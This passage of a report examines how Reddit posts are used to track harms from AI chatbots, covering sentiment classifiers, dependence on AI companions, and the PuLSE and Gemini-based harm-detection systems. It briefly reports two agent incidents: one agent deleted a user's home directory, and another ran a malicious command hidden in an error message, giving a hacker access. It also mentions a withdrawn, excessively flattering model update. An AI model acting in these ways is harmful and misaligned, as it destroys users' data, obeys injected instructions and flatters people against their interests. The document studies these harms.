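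### From posts to a weekly share

Researchers first decide which posts to collect. Some take posts from chosen subreddits. *Exploring Public Converse on AI via Reddit* (Chen, Khoei and Singh, 2026), for example, used forums about AI. Others search for keywords. Either choice affects the mood of the sample. *No AI on a Dead Planet* (Longo and Longo) compared how two forums discussed AI's effect on the environment. Posts in r/artificial were mostly neutral or positive, while those in r/climatechange were critical throughout.

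Software then scores each post. VADER, a popular free program, uses a list of about 7,500 words, emoticons and slang terms that ten people rated from −4 to +4. "Good" has a value of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5, according to PyPI's *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*. VADER adds up the values of the listed words in a text, after applying some rules. "Not" reverses a word's value, for example, and "very" or capital letters strengthen it. A formula then converts the sum, v, to a score between −1 and 1:

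**score = v / √(v² + 15)**

"The book was good" scores 1.9 / √(1.9² + 15) = 0.44. Under the usual cut-offs, a text is positive at 0.05 or above, negative at −0.05 or below, and neutral otherwise. But vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* lists the cut-offs as 0.5 and −0.5, which would make the same sentence neutral. Two teams using different cut-offs could therefore get quite different shares of positive, negative and neutral posts from the same data.

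RoBERTa is a language model that takes the whole sentence into account. The version most often used for this work was trained on about 124 million tweets written between 2018 and 2021, and then on tweets with sentiment labels. It gives a probability for each of the three labels (negative, neutral and positive), and the researcher keeps the most probable one. In an example from Hugging Face's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis* (2022), the model labels "Covid cases are increasing fast!" negative with a probability of 0.72.

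Finally, the researcher counts the labels for each week. If 380 of a week's 1,000 posts are negative, the line for negative posts is at 38% that week.

### Two posts with the same score

Suppose a user writes "Great, another outage". "Great" is the only word in the post that is on VADER's list, so the score is 3.1 / √(3.1² + 15) = 0.62. VADER rates this complaint as more positive than "The book was good".

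RoBERTa can do better because it was trained on many tweets in which "great, another" introduces something unwelcome. It might give probabilities of 0.70 for negative, 0.20 for neutral and 0.10 for positive (these numbers are invented). The label would be right in that case, but it won't always be. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, ran RoBERTa on 3,468 tweets, a quarter of them sarcastic. The average probability of the chosen label was 0.741 for sarcastic tweets and 0.770 for the others, a difference too small for low confidence to identify sarcastic posts. The tweets had no sentiment labels, so the test couldn't measure how often RoBERTa mislabeled them.

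Suppose another user writes "It's great, I talk to it until 4 a.m. every night". VADER again scores only the word "great" and gives 0.62. RoBERTa would probably label the post positive too, and both results would match its tone. But this person may be losing sleep to a chatbot they can't put down. A better classifier can correct the first post's score, but it wouldn't detect the possible harm in this one, because the score already measures the tone correctly.

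*LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026) used a large language model to rate sarcasm separately from sentiment in Reddit posts about shares. To save money and time, it gave the model only the first 400 characters of each post. That cutoff could remove important information from long personal accounts, where the worst part often comes late.

### How accurate the scores are

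VADER's creators reported an F1 score of 0.96 for sorting tweets into the three classes, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) cites these figures but found posts that VADER handled badly, including ones with sarcasm, mixed feelings or quotations. VADER scores the words in a quoted claim whether or not the writer agrees with it.

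Accuracy also falls on unfamiliar kinds of text. Shroff found that VADER was right on 70.1% of 5,000 Yelp reviews and RoBERTa on 82.2%. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) applied RoBERTa to app store reviews and acknowledged a similar mismatch, since reviews can be much more formal than tweets. Reddit posts are often longer than app store reviews or tweets.

Error rates can also change over time. When Shroff had two language models reword the Yelp reviews without changing their meaning, RoBERTa's accuracy rose to 88.0% on one model's versions and 86.0% on the other's. So if more Reddit users let AI polish their posts, the measured mood could shift even if opinions stayed the same. A change in who posts could have a similar effect. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports that these programs miss some of the emotion in men's writing.

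### 668,063 posts and 35 model releases

In August 2026, Rahimzadeh and colleagues published a study of how the mood of Reddit posts changes when companies release new AI models. They collected posts from 20 subreddits about AI products between October 2022 and December 2025. They dropped about 181,000 posts that had been deleted or removed, which left 668,063. Of these, 68% came from r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI.

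The team scored only posts that mentioned a single model. It used a large language model with written instructions instead of VADER or RoBERTa, and labelled 38% of the posts negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral.

To check the software, three people labelled 150 posts. By majority vote, 42 were negative, 82 neutral and 26 positive. The software's precision and recall imply that it labelled 51 negative, 65 neutral and 34 positive, so it tended to label posts negative or positive when people judged them neutral. Given these error rates, the standard correction for misclassified texts would lower the negative share from 38% to about 33% and the positive share from 20% to about 14%. Negative posts outnumber positive ones by about two to one with or without the correction. The correction is rough because the sample is small and the team chose it to include equal numbers of posts from each class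 predicted by an earlier version of the classifier.

The trends differed between companies. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, matched mostly by a fall in the neutral share. Google's shares changed in a similar way, but more slowly. Anthropic's negative share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, and its positive share rose from roughly 20% to 35%. Posts about Meta's models became more positive, and those about xAI and DeepSeek showed no clear trend over about a year.

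Each company's posts come mainly from its own forums, so these comparisons are also comparisons between communities. Rahimzadeh and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's good results came from friendly users in its own forums. They found that posts about its models were more often negative in forums about Claude, Anthropic's chatbot (36.7%), than elsewhere (28.7%). But the test pools the whole period, so it can't rule out that the forums' membership changed over time.

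To measure the reaction to a release, the team compared the shares in equal periods before and after it. The length of the periods depended on how often the company released models: 25 days for DeepSeek, 46 for OpenAI, 55 for Anthropic, 64 for Meta, 104 for Google and 131 for xAI. Of the 35 releases, 17 showed a statistically significant change, when one or two would be expected by chance. The table gives some of the results, with changes in percentage points.

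| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share | Change in negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2,264 | 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 (Anthropic) | 3,371 | 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2,695 | 2,206 | +4.0 | −7.7 |
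| Grok 3 (xAI) | 331 | 1,839 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

The change after GPT-5 is the best evidence that a sentiment series can detect a real reaction. With that many posts, chance would typically move the difference by less than one point, though the true figure is somewhat higher because the same people post repeatedly. The small changes after GPT-4o were not significant.

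The largest change followed DeepSeek R1, but it is harder to interpret. Only 119 posts came before it, and the number then grew 19-fold, so most of the people posting afterwards were probably newcomers. Their mood is weak evidence of whether anyone changed their mind.

The 2,695 posts counted as "after" Claude 4.1 appear to be the same ones counted as "before" Claude 4.5. The weeks they cover included a performance bug that Anthropic acknowledged and the start of new weekly usage limits. Some of the improvement after Claude 4.5 may therefore have come from the end of an unusually bad period.

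### What the negative posts were about

The researchers also had a language model sort the posts by theme, then read samples themselves. After DeepSeek R1, many complaints were about error messages and downtime, because more people wanted to use the model than the service could handle. After Claude 4.1, many were about the bug and the limits. Posts about pricing and limits became more common even after Claude 4, the best-received release.

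After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some users wrote as if they had lost a companion, while others complained that their writing and coding routines had broken. Both kinds of post raise the share of negative posts, but only the first suggests emotional dependence. The share of posts describing the chatbot as a confidant or therapist fell by 4.1 points after the release, though the increase in other complaints may be the only reason.

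An exploratory mapping published on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, looked at how tone varies by subject. It used 40 Reddit searches, with terms such as "AI safety", "EU AI Act" and "AI replace jobs", to collect posts from January 29 to March 1, 2026. Removing irrelevant forums left 6,374 posts. Software grouped them by similarity of meaning, which produced 23 usable topics, the largest with about 10% of the posts. RoBERTa scored the posts' sentiment.

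The most negative topics were close to everyday life, such as losing work to AI, AI-generated spam, cheating in schools and distrust of particular AI companies. Posts about regulation or business use were near neutral or slightly positive. The mapping covers only one month, so it can't show a trend, and searches like these would rarely find someone describing their own relationship with a chatbot.

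Because some topics draw more negative posts than others, a sentiment series can also mislead when the mix of topics changes. Suppose 70% of posts about jobs are negative, compared with 35% of all others. If a wave of layoffs raises the share of posts about jobs from 10% to 20%, the overall negative share will rise from 38.5% to 42%, even though the mood within each topic is unchanged.

### Forums where people discuss harm

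One way to study harm more directly is to collect posts only from forums where people discuss it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, February 2026) covers 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 in two such forums. Members of r/AIDangers mostly discuss risks to society, and members of r/ChatbotAddiction discuss compulsive use and attempts to stop. The researchers used language models to help identify 14 themes and assign each post a main theme.

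The largest group of themes, labelled "self-regulation difficulties", made up 38.57% of posts. That percentage is based on counts that total only 1,185 posts, fewer than half of the 2,428. Of the 457 posts in the group, 225 were about recovery, support or coping, so a rise in the group's share could mean that more people were getting help.

The share could also fall just because r/AIDangers became busier. Zhu and colleagues make no claim about how common these problems are, and they warn that people who quietly stop using chatbots may be missing from the data.

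The researchers also used a classifier to estimate the emotions in each post. Sadness and disgust were highest in posts about self-regulation, and fear was highest in posts about losing control of AI and about technical risks. One post, from a forum for people trying to quit using AI, described a long emotional dependence on an AI system, followed by distress when the platform changed. The classifier gave it 0.22 for disgust, 0.16 for fear and almost zero for joy.

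### Happy posts from people who may be dependent

The mood is often different in forums where people celebrate their relationships with AI companions. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used three language models to code 5,504 posts from forums about AI companions. Among the 2,500 posts in which people wrote about their own bot, 33% expressed positive emotion, 18% negative and 16% a mixture, while 33% had no emotional language. Fabes had searched for phrases such as "I love" and "soulmate", which probably made the sample more emotional. The study did not measure whether anyone was harmed.

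*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of the forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, looked for reports of harm. It found emotional dependency or addiction in 9.5% of 1,506 posts and no mention of harm in 71%. One writer who had lost an AI companion felt as if "a good friend had died". A word list would count "good" and "friend" as positive and "died" as negative, so the combined score is a poor measure of how badly the person was affected.

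*Technically Love* (2026) quotes a user who is "deeply in love" with an AI husband who "makes me so happy". It treats such posts, 6.07% of its sample, as accounts of stable and satisfying relationships. That may well be right, but someone who is dependent on an AI partner could write the same thing.

Evidence from outside Reddit suggests that the problem is general, since people can like an interaction at the time even if it does them no good later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined chatbot conversations that could weaken a user's control over their own beliefs or decisions. When users rated these conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average.

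*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports that negative emotions often accompanied dependence on AI, especially after an AI companion's behaviour changed. One participant was sad to have no one but an AI to confide in.

Negative feelings may surface when a product changes. Fabes recounts that after the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, many grieving users posted on Reddit. Their attachment had formed over the preceding months, when they may have been posting happily. A tracker of negative mood would have dated the problem to the week of the update, and might have shown mood improving while the problem developed. The GPT-5 backlash also fits this pattern.

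### Reading mood as a harm rate

Suppose someone still uses the share of negative posts to measure harm. The table gives three invented weeks in which harmed people write a small part of all posts. A third of the harmed people's posts are negative, and the rest are grateful or neutral.

| | Ordinary week | Outage | Harm doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by harmed people | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Of these, negative | 10 | 10 | 20 |
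| Posts by everyone else | 970 | 1,070 | 970 |
| Of these, negative | 370 | 470 | 370 |
| Negative share of all posts | 38.0% | 43.6% | 37.9% |

An outage that brings 100 extra complaints raises the share of posts scored negative by more than five percentage points, while doubling the number of posts from harmed people lowers it slightly.

In the equation for flagged posts, s is now the share of harmed people's posts that are negative (33%), and f is the share of everyone else's that are (38%). More posts from harmed people raise the overall negative share only if s is greater than f. Here s is smaller, so they lower it. If s and f were equal, the negative share wouldn't respond to harm at all, and the usual correction, which divides by s − f, would be impossible. When they are close, small errors in either one produce large errors in the corrected result.

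Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave their language model instructions that would probably keep s low for emotional dependence. They defined sentiment as the writer's attitude to the product and told the model not to infer unstated emotions. Praise from a dependent user counts as positive, and a request for help counts as neutral unless the user reports a good or bad experience with the system. These rules are sensible for studying reactions to a product, which was the purpose.

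To turn such a series into a harm rate, researchers would first have to estimate s and f. They could give a sample of Reddit users a questionnaire on dependence and, with their permission, score their posts. They would have to repeat this regularly, since every outage or price rise changes f and every update to a companion may change s. This would give them the share of posts written by harmed people, but they would also need the posting rate to work out the number of people. It is probably easier to ignore tone and look for descriptions of the harm itself, as two systems built in 2026 do.

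## 2026: two systems built to detect AI harms early

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation) to notice when people on r/ChatGPT start posting more about a subject. Dai, Garcia and colleagues report in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) that PuLSE could have detected a rise in emotional reliance on ChatGPT in October 2024, about six months before the subject was widely discussed. Because the alert has a date, it can be compared with what people already knew at the time.

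The team collected posts from December 1, 2022, the day the forum opened, to November 30, 2025. They left out posts that users had deleted or moderators had removed, and those with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments. That left 137,154 posts by 89,346 users, with a median of 107 posts a day. About half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before, so a few very active users can't explain the trends.

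### Subjects that nobody chose in advance

PuLSE works without a preset list of harms. It first turns each post into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes each embedding as a mixture of a few patterns, called features, from a fixed set. Training adjusts the features until the mixtures reproduce the original numbers as closely as possible. To study the full three years, Dai and colleagues used 128 features and allowed each post only four. Because of this limit, each feature tends to correspond to one recognisable subject.

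One post can count towards several subjects. For example, a post by someone who has lost a long conversation about their anxiety might score 0.6 on a therapy feature, 0.5 on a feature for missing chats and zero on almost everything else (these scores are invented).

The autoencoder produces features without names, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to suggest names based on example posts. They set aside 42 features that were too general, too rare or outside their focus, such as image generation. They then used GPT-4.1 mini to identify which of the other 86 applied to each post. Two older methods for finding patterns in text also produced a therapy feature, so that result doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

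The table shows how the share of posts on some subjects changed. If a subject peaked before the end of the study, the last column gives the month of the peak.

| Subject | January 2023 | November 2025 or peak |
|---|---|---|
| Using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Attachment to or companionship with AI | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) |
| Romantic relationships with AI | 0.4% | 0.9% |
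| Programming | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Predictions about future AI | 5.6% | 1.7% |

There were 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, but only 364 were about both.

### The rise after GPT-4o

Posts about therapy and posts about companionship each made up a fairly steady share of the forum until the spring of 2024, when both shares began to rise. The best-fitting date for the change is May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. To test how firm this date was, the researchers redrew the posts at random 100 times and got the same date in 79 of the redraws for therapy and 63 for companionship.

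However, the method could only assign a change to one of twelve release dates chosen beforehand. The dates on either side of GPT-4o's release on May 13, 2024, were January 10 and July 30, so a rise that began in April or June could easily have been assigned to May 13. OpenAI also added a memory feature to ChatGPT on April 29, which might encourage attachment, but that date was not among the twelve. Dai and colleagues say they are not making a formal causal claim. Their data show that the rise began around the time of GPT-4o's release, but not how much of it the model caused.

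The share of therapy posts rose from 0.7% to 3.0%, and the disappearance of posts about other things, such as programming, can't be the main explanation. For the share to rise that much without more therapy posts, the total number of posts would have had to fall by more than three quarters, and the researchers found no trend in volume that could account for the changes.

A change in the posting rate is harder to rule out. Dai and colleagues interpret the fall in programming posts as a sign that using ChatGPT for code had become too ordinary to post about. If posts about a use can fall while the use itself grows, a rise in therapy posts is weak evidence of how many people use ChatGPT for therapy. People may have become more willing to talk about it, or may have found GPT-4o's replies more worth sharing.

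### A test that can run every day

To turn such trends into alerts, PuLSE needs a rule for when a rise is large enough to report. Ordinary statistical tests are designed to be used once. If an official ran a separate test each day with a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one within 30 days would be 96%.

PuLSE uses a test that stays valid under continuous checking. It compares each day's share of posts in which a feature is active with a threshold, which is 1.05 times the average share before monitoring began. The calculation resembles a gambler's account that starts at 1 and changes every day:

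**new balance = old balance × (1 + λ × (x − m))**

Here x is the day's share and m is the threshold. The stake, λ, is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier days. The balance grows when the share is above the threshold and shrinks when it is below. PuLSE raises an alert when the balance passes 10.

If the expected share never exceeds the threshold, the balance can't grow on average, whatever the stake. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the balance ever reaching ten times its starting value is then at most one in ten, however long the test runs. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10% when monitoring several features, PuLSE divides the 10% among them. With three features, each balance has to reach 30 times its starting value, and with 64 it has to reach 640 times.

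The table gives an invented example of how long this takes. The feature was active in 10% of past posts, so the threshold is 10.5%. The share then jumps to 12.5% or 20.5% and stays there, and the stake is always at its maximum of 1.

| Features monitored | Balance needed | Days to alert at 12.5% | Days to alert at 20.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 117 | 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 172 | 36 |
| 64 | 640 | 327 | 68 |

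A modest rise takes months to trigger an alert even under these favourable assumptions. The protection against false alarms slows the system down, so it is better suited to detecting gradual changes in how people use a product than sudden dangers.

The features can also go out of date, so PuLSE runs a similar test on how well the autoencoder reproduces new posts. When the error becomes too large, PuLSE learns a new set of 64 features. In the three years of data, this happened in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025.

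### How early was the warning?

Dai and colleagues published alert dates for five features. These are the dates when monitoring began soon after PuLSE learned the feature:

| Feature | Monitored alone | With two others | With all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | Oct 20, 2024 | Oct 29, 2024 | Dec 17, 2024 |
| Gratitude toward ChatGPT | Oct 25, 2024 | Nov 12, 2024 | Jan 5, 2025 |
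| Medical and psychological advice | Dec 19, 2024 | Feb 19, 2025 | May 30, 2025 |
| AI consciousness and sentience | Feb 1, 2025 | Feb 27, 2025 | May 7, 2025 |
| Spirituality and metaphysics | Mar 8, 2025 | Apr 11, 2025 | May 29, 2025 |

The date the paper highlights, October 29, 2024, holds only if someone was monitoring the emotional reliance feature and two others. It was 169 days after GPT-4o's release and six months before OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model extremely flattering. That episode drew wide attention to how chatbots affect their users.

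Nobody received this alert, because the researchers ran the test afterwards on old posts. They also chose the therapy feature by hand, already knowing that emotional reliance had become a public concern. An analyst in 2024 who didn't know which subject would matter would have needed to monitor all 64 features and would have got the alert on December 17, still more than four months before the withdrawal.

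Such an analyst would also have had to deal with other alerts. The threshold is only 5% above the past level, and many subjects rose by far more than that over the three years. In the paper's fitted trends, posts about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) rose eightfold, and posts about ChatGPT's memory rose almost fourfold. Dai and colleagues don't report how many of the 64 features would have triggered an alert, so readers can't tell how much the therapy alert would have stood out.

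Monitored alone, the gratitude feature would have triggered an alert five days after the therapy feature, but the researchers doubt that anyone would have considered gratitude important at the time. In hindsight, the gratitude could be a sign of growing attachment, but an analyst could just as reasonably have concluded that users liked the new model.

The choice of the therapy feature relied partly on hindsight, but a safety team that read OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o would have had good reason to monitor the subject. The report had a section on emotional reliance and described test users whose language suggested that they were forming a bond with the model.

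The same report weakens the claim that PuLSE could have been first. According to the paper's abstract, the alert would have come months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged this effect. That is right if it means acknowledging that many ordinary users were becoming attached, but OpenAI had named the risk two months before the alert. Journalists had also noticed people using chatbots for therapy. The paper cites a *Washington Post* article from October 25, 2024, four days before the alert. PuLSE would have added evidence that the practice was growing on r/ChatGPT, which individual stories could not provide.

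No one could have run exactly this system in October 2024, because GPT-4.1 mini, which named the features, came out on April 14, 2025 (Willison 2025, *GPT-4.1*). The timeline in the PuLSE paper gives the same date for the GPT-4.1 release. But the alert depends on the autoencoder's scores, not on the names. A person could have named 64 features by reading some posts from each, and an older language model could probably have done it too. The data also contain a small amount of hindsight, since a live system would have to process new posts before anyone knew which ones would receive two comments or be removed by moderators.

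A website now applies PuLSE to new posts every day, so future alerts can be judged without these reservations.

### What the false-alarm bound covers

The 10% limit applies to mistakes about the share of posts. If a newspaper story doubled the posting rate, an alert would be correct by PuLSE's definition but would mislead anyone tracking the harm itself. The guarantee also restarts whenever someone changes the list of monitored features, so the chance of a false alarm over several years can exceed 10%.

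Therapy posts are not reports of harm either. Among those that don't mention companionship, 20% are personal stories about ChatGPT's positive effects, compared with 1.8% of all posts. The alert could give a researcher a reason to start reading posts or interviewing users, but it could not show whether more people were coming to harm.

### Collecting posts about harm directly

The other system, unlike the first, looks for posts about AI harms. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava et al., October 2026) presents the series of language-model steps it uses to find and sort them. Most of the team worked at Google, where Rowe, from the University of Edinburgh, did the research as a student researcher.

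The team started with 5,754,505 posts from 1,000 subreddits, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to flag posts that described an AI harm, which came to about 575,000, or 10%. The model then summarised the flagged posts and extracted short phrases from them, such as "API token leaks". It merged similar phrases in batches until about 43,000 remained, and arranged the 20,000 most common ones into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Finally, it assigned each flagged post to every category that fitted. All the processing, including test runs, cost about $3,500, so repeating it every few months would be affordable.

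| Category | Posts |
|---|---|
| User frustration | 259,820 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 94,005 |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 |
| Technical failures | 80,345 |
| Platform rules and moderation | 77,704 |
| Privacy violations | 73,815 |
| Algorithmic bias and unfairness | 70,157 |
| Financial harm and scams | 65,094 |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 50,670 |
| Misleading content | 45,170 |
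| Cybersecurity | 14,181 |
| Copyright and creative work | 9,157 |

Many of the 575,000 posts describe minor problems. The largest subcategory, with 99,458 posts, is "Low-Severity Annoyances and Minor Inconveniences". Within psychological distress, 19,100 posts concern addiction, dependency or over-reliance, and 5,393 concern severe mental health crises or self-harm.

Half of the posts about psychological distress, 40,959, are about anxiety over AI itself, including fear of losing one's job to it. Rowe and colleagues counted these fears as harms when the writer was clearly distressed. This is defensible because anxiety is unpleasant whether or not the feared event happens. But Lamb and colleagues counted people who had flu separately from those who were worried about it. Rowe and colleagues' total includes worried people as well as injured ones, so alarming news about AI could raise it even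 if injuries stayed the same.

### Finding harms that experts had left out

Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with an expert list of 24 AI risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They judged that their scheme fully covered 13 of the risks and partly covered 8. It did not cover the concentration of power, environmental damage, or the welfare and rights of AI systems, which people do not usually post about from personal experience.

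The Reddit posts produced subcategories that the expert list lacks. One covers delivery drivers and other gig workers who say that algorithms set their pay unpredictably, and another covers grief over AI companions that a company has changed or withdrawn. Some reports described specific incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. In another case, an agent trying to fix an installation error ran a malicious command hidden in the error message, which gave a hacker access to the computer.

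This is the best evidence that Reddit can reveal a kind of harm nobody thought to search for. But the method favours harms that many people already describe. Only the 20,000 most common merged phrases reached the step that created the categories. The researchers did find posts about several of the expert risks missing from the categories, but too few to form a category. The method would probably also miss a new harm that had affected only a few dozen people. For early warning, an analyst would also need to look at rare phrases that had recently begun to spread.

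### Spikes of grief

About 8,500 posts, 1.5% of the total, concern grief over an AI companion. More than half came from r/CharacterAI, r/ChatGPTcomplaints and r/ChatGPT. Weekly posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it permanently retired GPT-4o after bringing it back. Smaller rises followed changes at the companion service Character.AI, which restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and withdrew older models in the spring of 2026.

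The PuLSE data suggest what the August spike contained. In the week after GPT-5's release, r/ChatGPT received 4,898 posts, several times the usual number, and 1,332 of them were complaints about the change. At least 406 of these complaints, or 30%, involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. Both studies include posts from r/ChatGPT, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sources would be.

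These spikes probably reflect real changes in distress, since their timing matches known events and the writers describe what they lost. The spikes don't show how many people were grieving, because the posting rate may have risen too.

The spikes are less impressive as early warning. Rowe and colleagues write that the effects appeared in their data within days, but they did the analysis in August 2026, a year after the first spike. OpenAI hardly needed such a system to learn about the reaction, since it brought GPT-4o back in response to complaints. The posts may be more useful for planning the next withdrawal of a model. Recent research on ending AI relationships recommends advance notice, a gradual transition and a way to save old conversations. Rowe and colleagues think these measures would meet the needs that users expressed most often.

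The team also reports slower trends. Posts about runaway agents and related security problems rose steeply in early 2026, and complaints about exaggerated claims for AI at work made up a steadily growing share. Unlike Dai and colleagues, the team set no alert threshold and no limit on false alarms. They chose three trends to describe from a much larger number.

### Choosing forums by how they ended up

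How the team chose the 1,000 subreddits may have created part of this growth. They sampled posts from every active subreddit in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study, and kept the subreddits with the highest proportions of AI harm posts. They then tracked those subreddits back to January 2025.

Suppose there are 2,000 forums of equal size. In each two-month period, harm posts make up 15% of the posts in a new random half of the forums and 5% in the other half, so the overall share is always 10%. If researchers choose the 1,000 forums that are high in May and June 2026, harm posts will make up 15% of their sample for those months. In earlier periods only about half of those forums were high, so their average was about 10%. Harm posts will therefore appear to have become about 50% more common, even though their overall share hasn't changed.

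Chance would contribute to this in small forums. A subreddit needed only 60 suitable posts to qualify. If its true share of harm posts was 10%, a sample of 60 could easily show anything between 2% and 18%, and forums whose samples happened to show a high share were more likely to be included.

Lasting changes in forums have a similar effect, spread over many months. A forum for a new AI agent that filled with complaints during 2026 would be included, but one that was full of complaints in early 2025 and then went quiet would not. This could exaggerate the rise in posts about agents in particular. Deletions might add to the problem, because the team's data source removes posts that users delete, and users have had more time to delete older posts.

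None of this explains the grief spike of August 2025, which came in the middle of the period and then subsided. The slower trends may still be real, since AI agents did become much more capable and more widely used in early 2026. The size of the effect is unknown, but the team could estimate it by repeating the analysis with forums chosen by their harm share in January and February 2025. That choice would push the trend downwards for the same reason, so the true trend would probably lie between the two results.

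The percentages also need care because Rowe and colleagues divide the number of posts in a subcategory by the number of all harm posts, not by all posts on the forums. A fall in complaints about outages would therefore raise the other subcategories' shares.

### How many harm posts the filter missed

To check the filter that produced the 575,000 posts, two researchers read 50 posts it had flagged and 50 it had not. Rowe and colleagues report a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. These figures imply that 35 of the 50 flagged posts and 1 of the 50 unflagged posts were about AI harm, so the filter caught 35 of the 36 relevant posts in the sample.

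But the sample contains equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, while the full dataset has nine unflagged posts for every flagged one. One miss in 50 therefore represents many missed posts in the full dataset. The last row of the table scales up the results to account for this. The paper does not include that calculation.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Posts checked | 50 | 50 |
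| Really about AI harm | 35 | 1 |
| Posts in the full dataset | 574,761 | 5,179,744 |
| Harm posts at the same rates | about 402,000 | about 104,000 |

On these figures the filter found 402,000 of about 506,000 harm posts, a recall of 0.80 instead of 0.97. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed post. A standard 95% interval for one miss in 50 runs from 0.05% to 10.7%, which puts recall between 0.42 and 0.99, even if the precision of 0.70 is exactly right. To narrow the range, the researchers would have to read more unflagged posts, perhaps a few thousand.

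If 30% of the flagged posts are mistakes, about 172,000 posts in the dataset are not about AI harm. The researchers expected the sorting step to remove such posts, but only 21,629 ended up under "Other". Most of the mistakes therefore seem to have been given a specific category, and many may be among the complaints about ordinary software problems.

The accuracy of the individual categories is mostly unknown. Two researchers checked 129 category labels on 60 posts and judged 89.2% of them correct, though they had agreed only 71.7% of the time before discussing their disagreements. There are 59 possible labels, so the check covered an average of about two examples of each, which is too few to establish how reliable the grief or dependency series is.

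The trends are also reliable only if the filter's error rates stayed constant. The check of 100 posts covered all 18 months together and was far too small to show whether the rates changed.

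## 2023 to 2026: changes in who posts on Reddit, why, and under what rules

The posting rate can change even if a filter's error rates don't. It depends on who uses Reddit, what they think is worth writing about and what the site allows, all of which have changed since 2023.

### Most visitors can't post

Reddit's audience figures are a poor guide to how many people post there. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years*, reports that 60% of the site's daily visitors in the second quarter of 2026 (77.7 million of 130.3 million) were logged out, and they could not post without logging in. PPC Land's *Reddit hits 116m users as Google search traffic remains flat* reports that the number of logged-out users grew by 24% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, compared with 14% for logged-in users.

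If a tracker had divided harm posts by visitors, its rate would therefore have fallen as readers arrived, and it would rise if they left. A 12% drop in visitors would raise the rate by 14% even if the posts stayed the same. Dividing by all posts avoids this problem.

Growth in Reddit's membership is harder to deal with. The posting rate (d) is the share of harmed people who use Reddit multiplied by the chance that one of those users posts about the harm. Pew Research Center surveys found that 22% of US adults used Reddit in 2023 and 26% in 2025. If harmed people joined at the same pace as everyone else, d rose by about 18% from membership growth alone. Measuring harm reports as a share of posts removes most of this rise, because new members also post about other things.

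Reddit's users are not typical of chatbot users. Dai and colleagues describe them as disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and Rowe and colleagues add that Americans are overrepresented. The American share of daily visitors fell between the second and third quarters of 2026, as their number dropped by 5% in the United States and rose by 3% elsewhere, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). Rowe and colleagues did not systematically test their language model on posts in languages other than English. If it misses more harm posts in Spanish or Hindi than in English, a more international Reddit would lower their harm share.

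### A forum of newcomers

First-time posters write about half of each day's posts on r/ChatGPT. The share is 65% if calculated from Dai and colleagues' totals for users and posts. The median user posted once, and only 32 people posted more than 50 times.

Researchers who worry about a changing population often follow a fixed panel of the same people, but this turnover makes that method nearly useless on r/ChatGPT. The 2,253 posts about using ChatGPT for therapy came from 2,052 people, so only 9% were repeat posts on the subject. Following a panel's accounts across all of Reddit, as Smith and colleagues did when they studied opioids, would work better but would still miss newcomers.

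The number of posts on r/ChatGPT did not grow with the number of subscribers. Over the same three years, ChatGPT's user base grew towards a billion, so the average user became much less likely to post.

The share of posts about a harm is closer to a measure of harm per user than of total harm. If the number of ChatGPT users doubled and the same fraction became dependent on it, twice as many people would be dependent, but the forum would still get about 125 posts a day, with the same share about dependence. Anyone who wants the total has to multiply the share by the number of users, which usually means relying on the company's figures.

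### Moving to other forums

Posts about programming and role-playing games became a smaller share of r/ChatGPT over the three years. Dai and colleagues suggest that some of these users moved to specialised subreddits as they gained experience, though they did not measure this.

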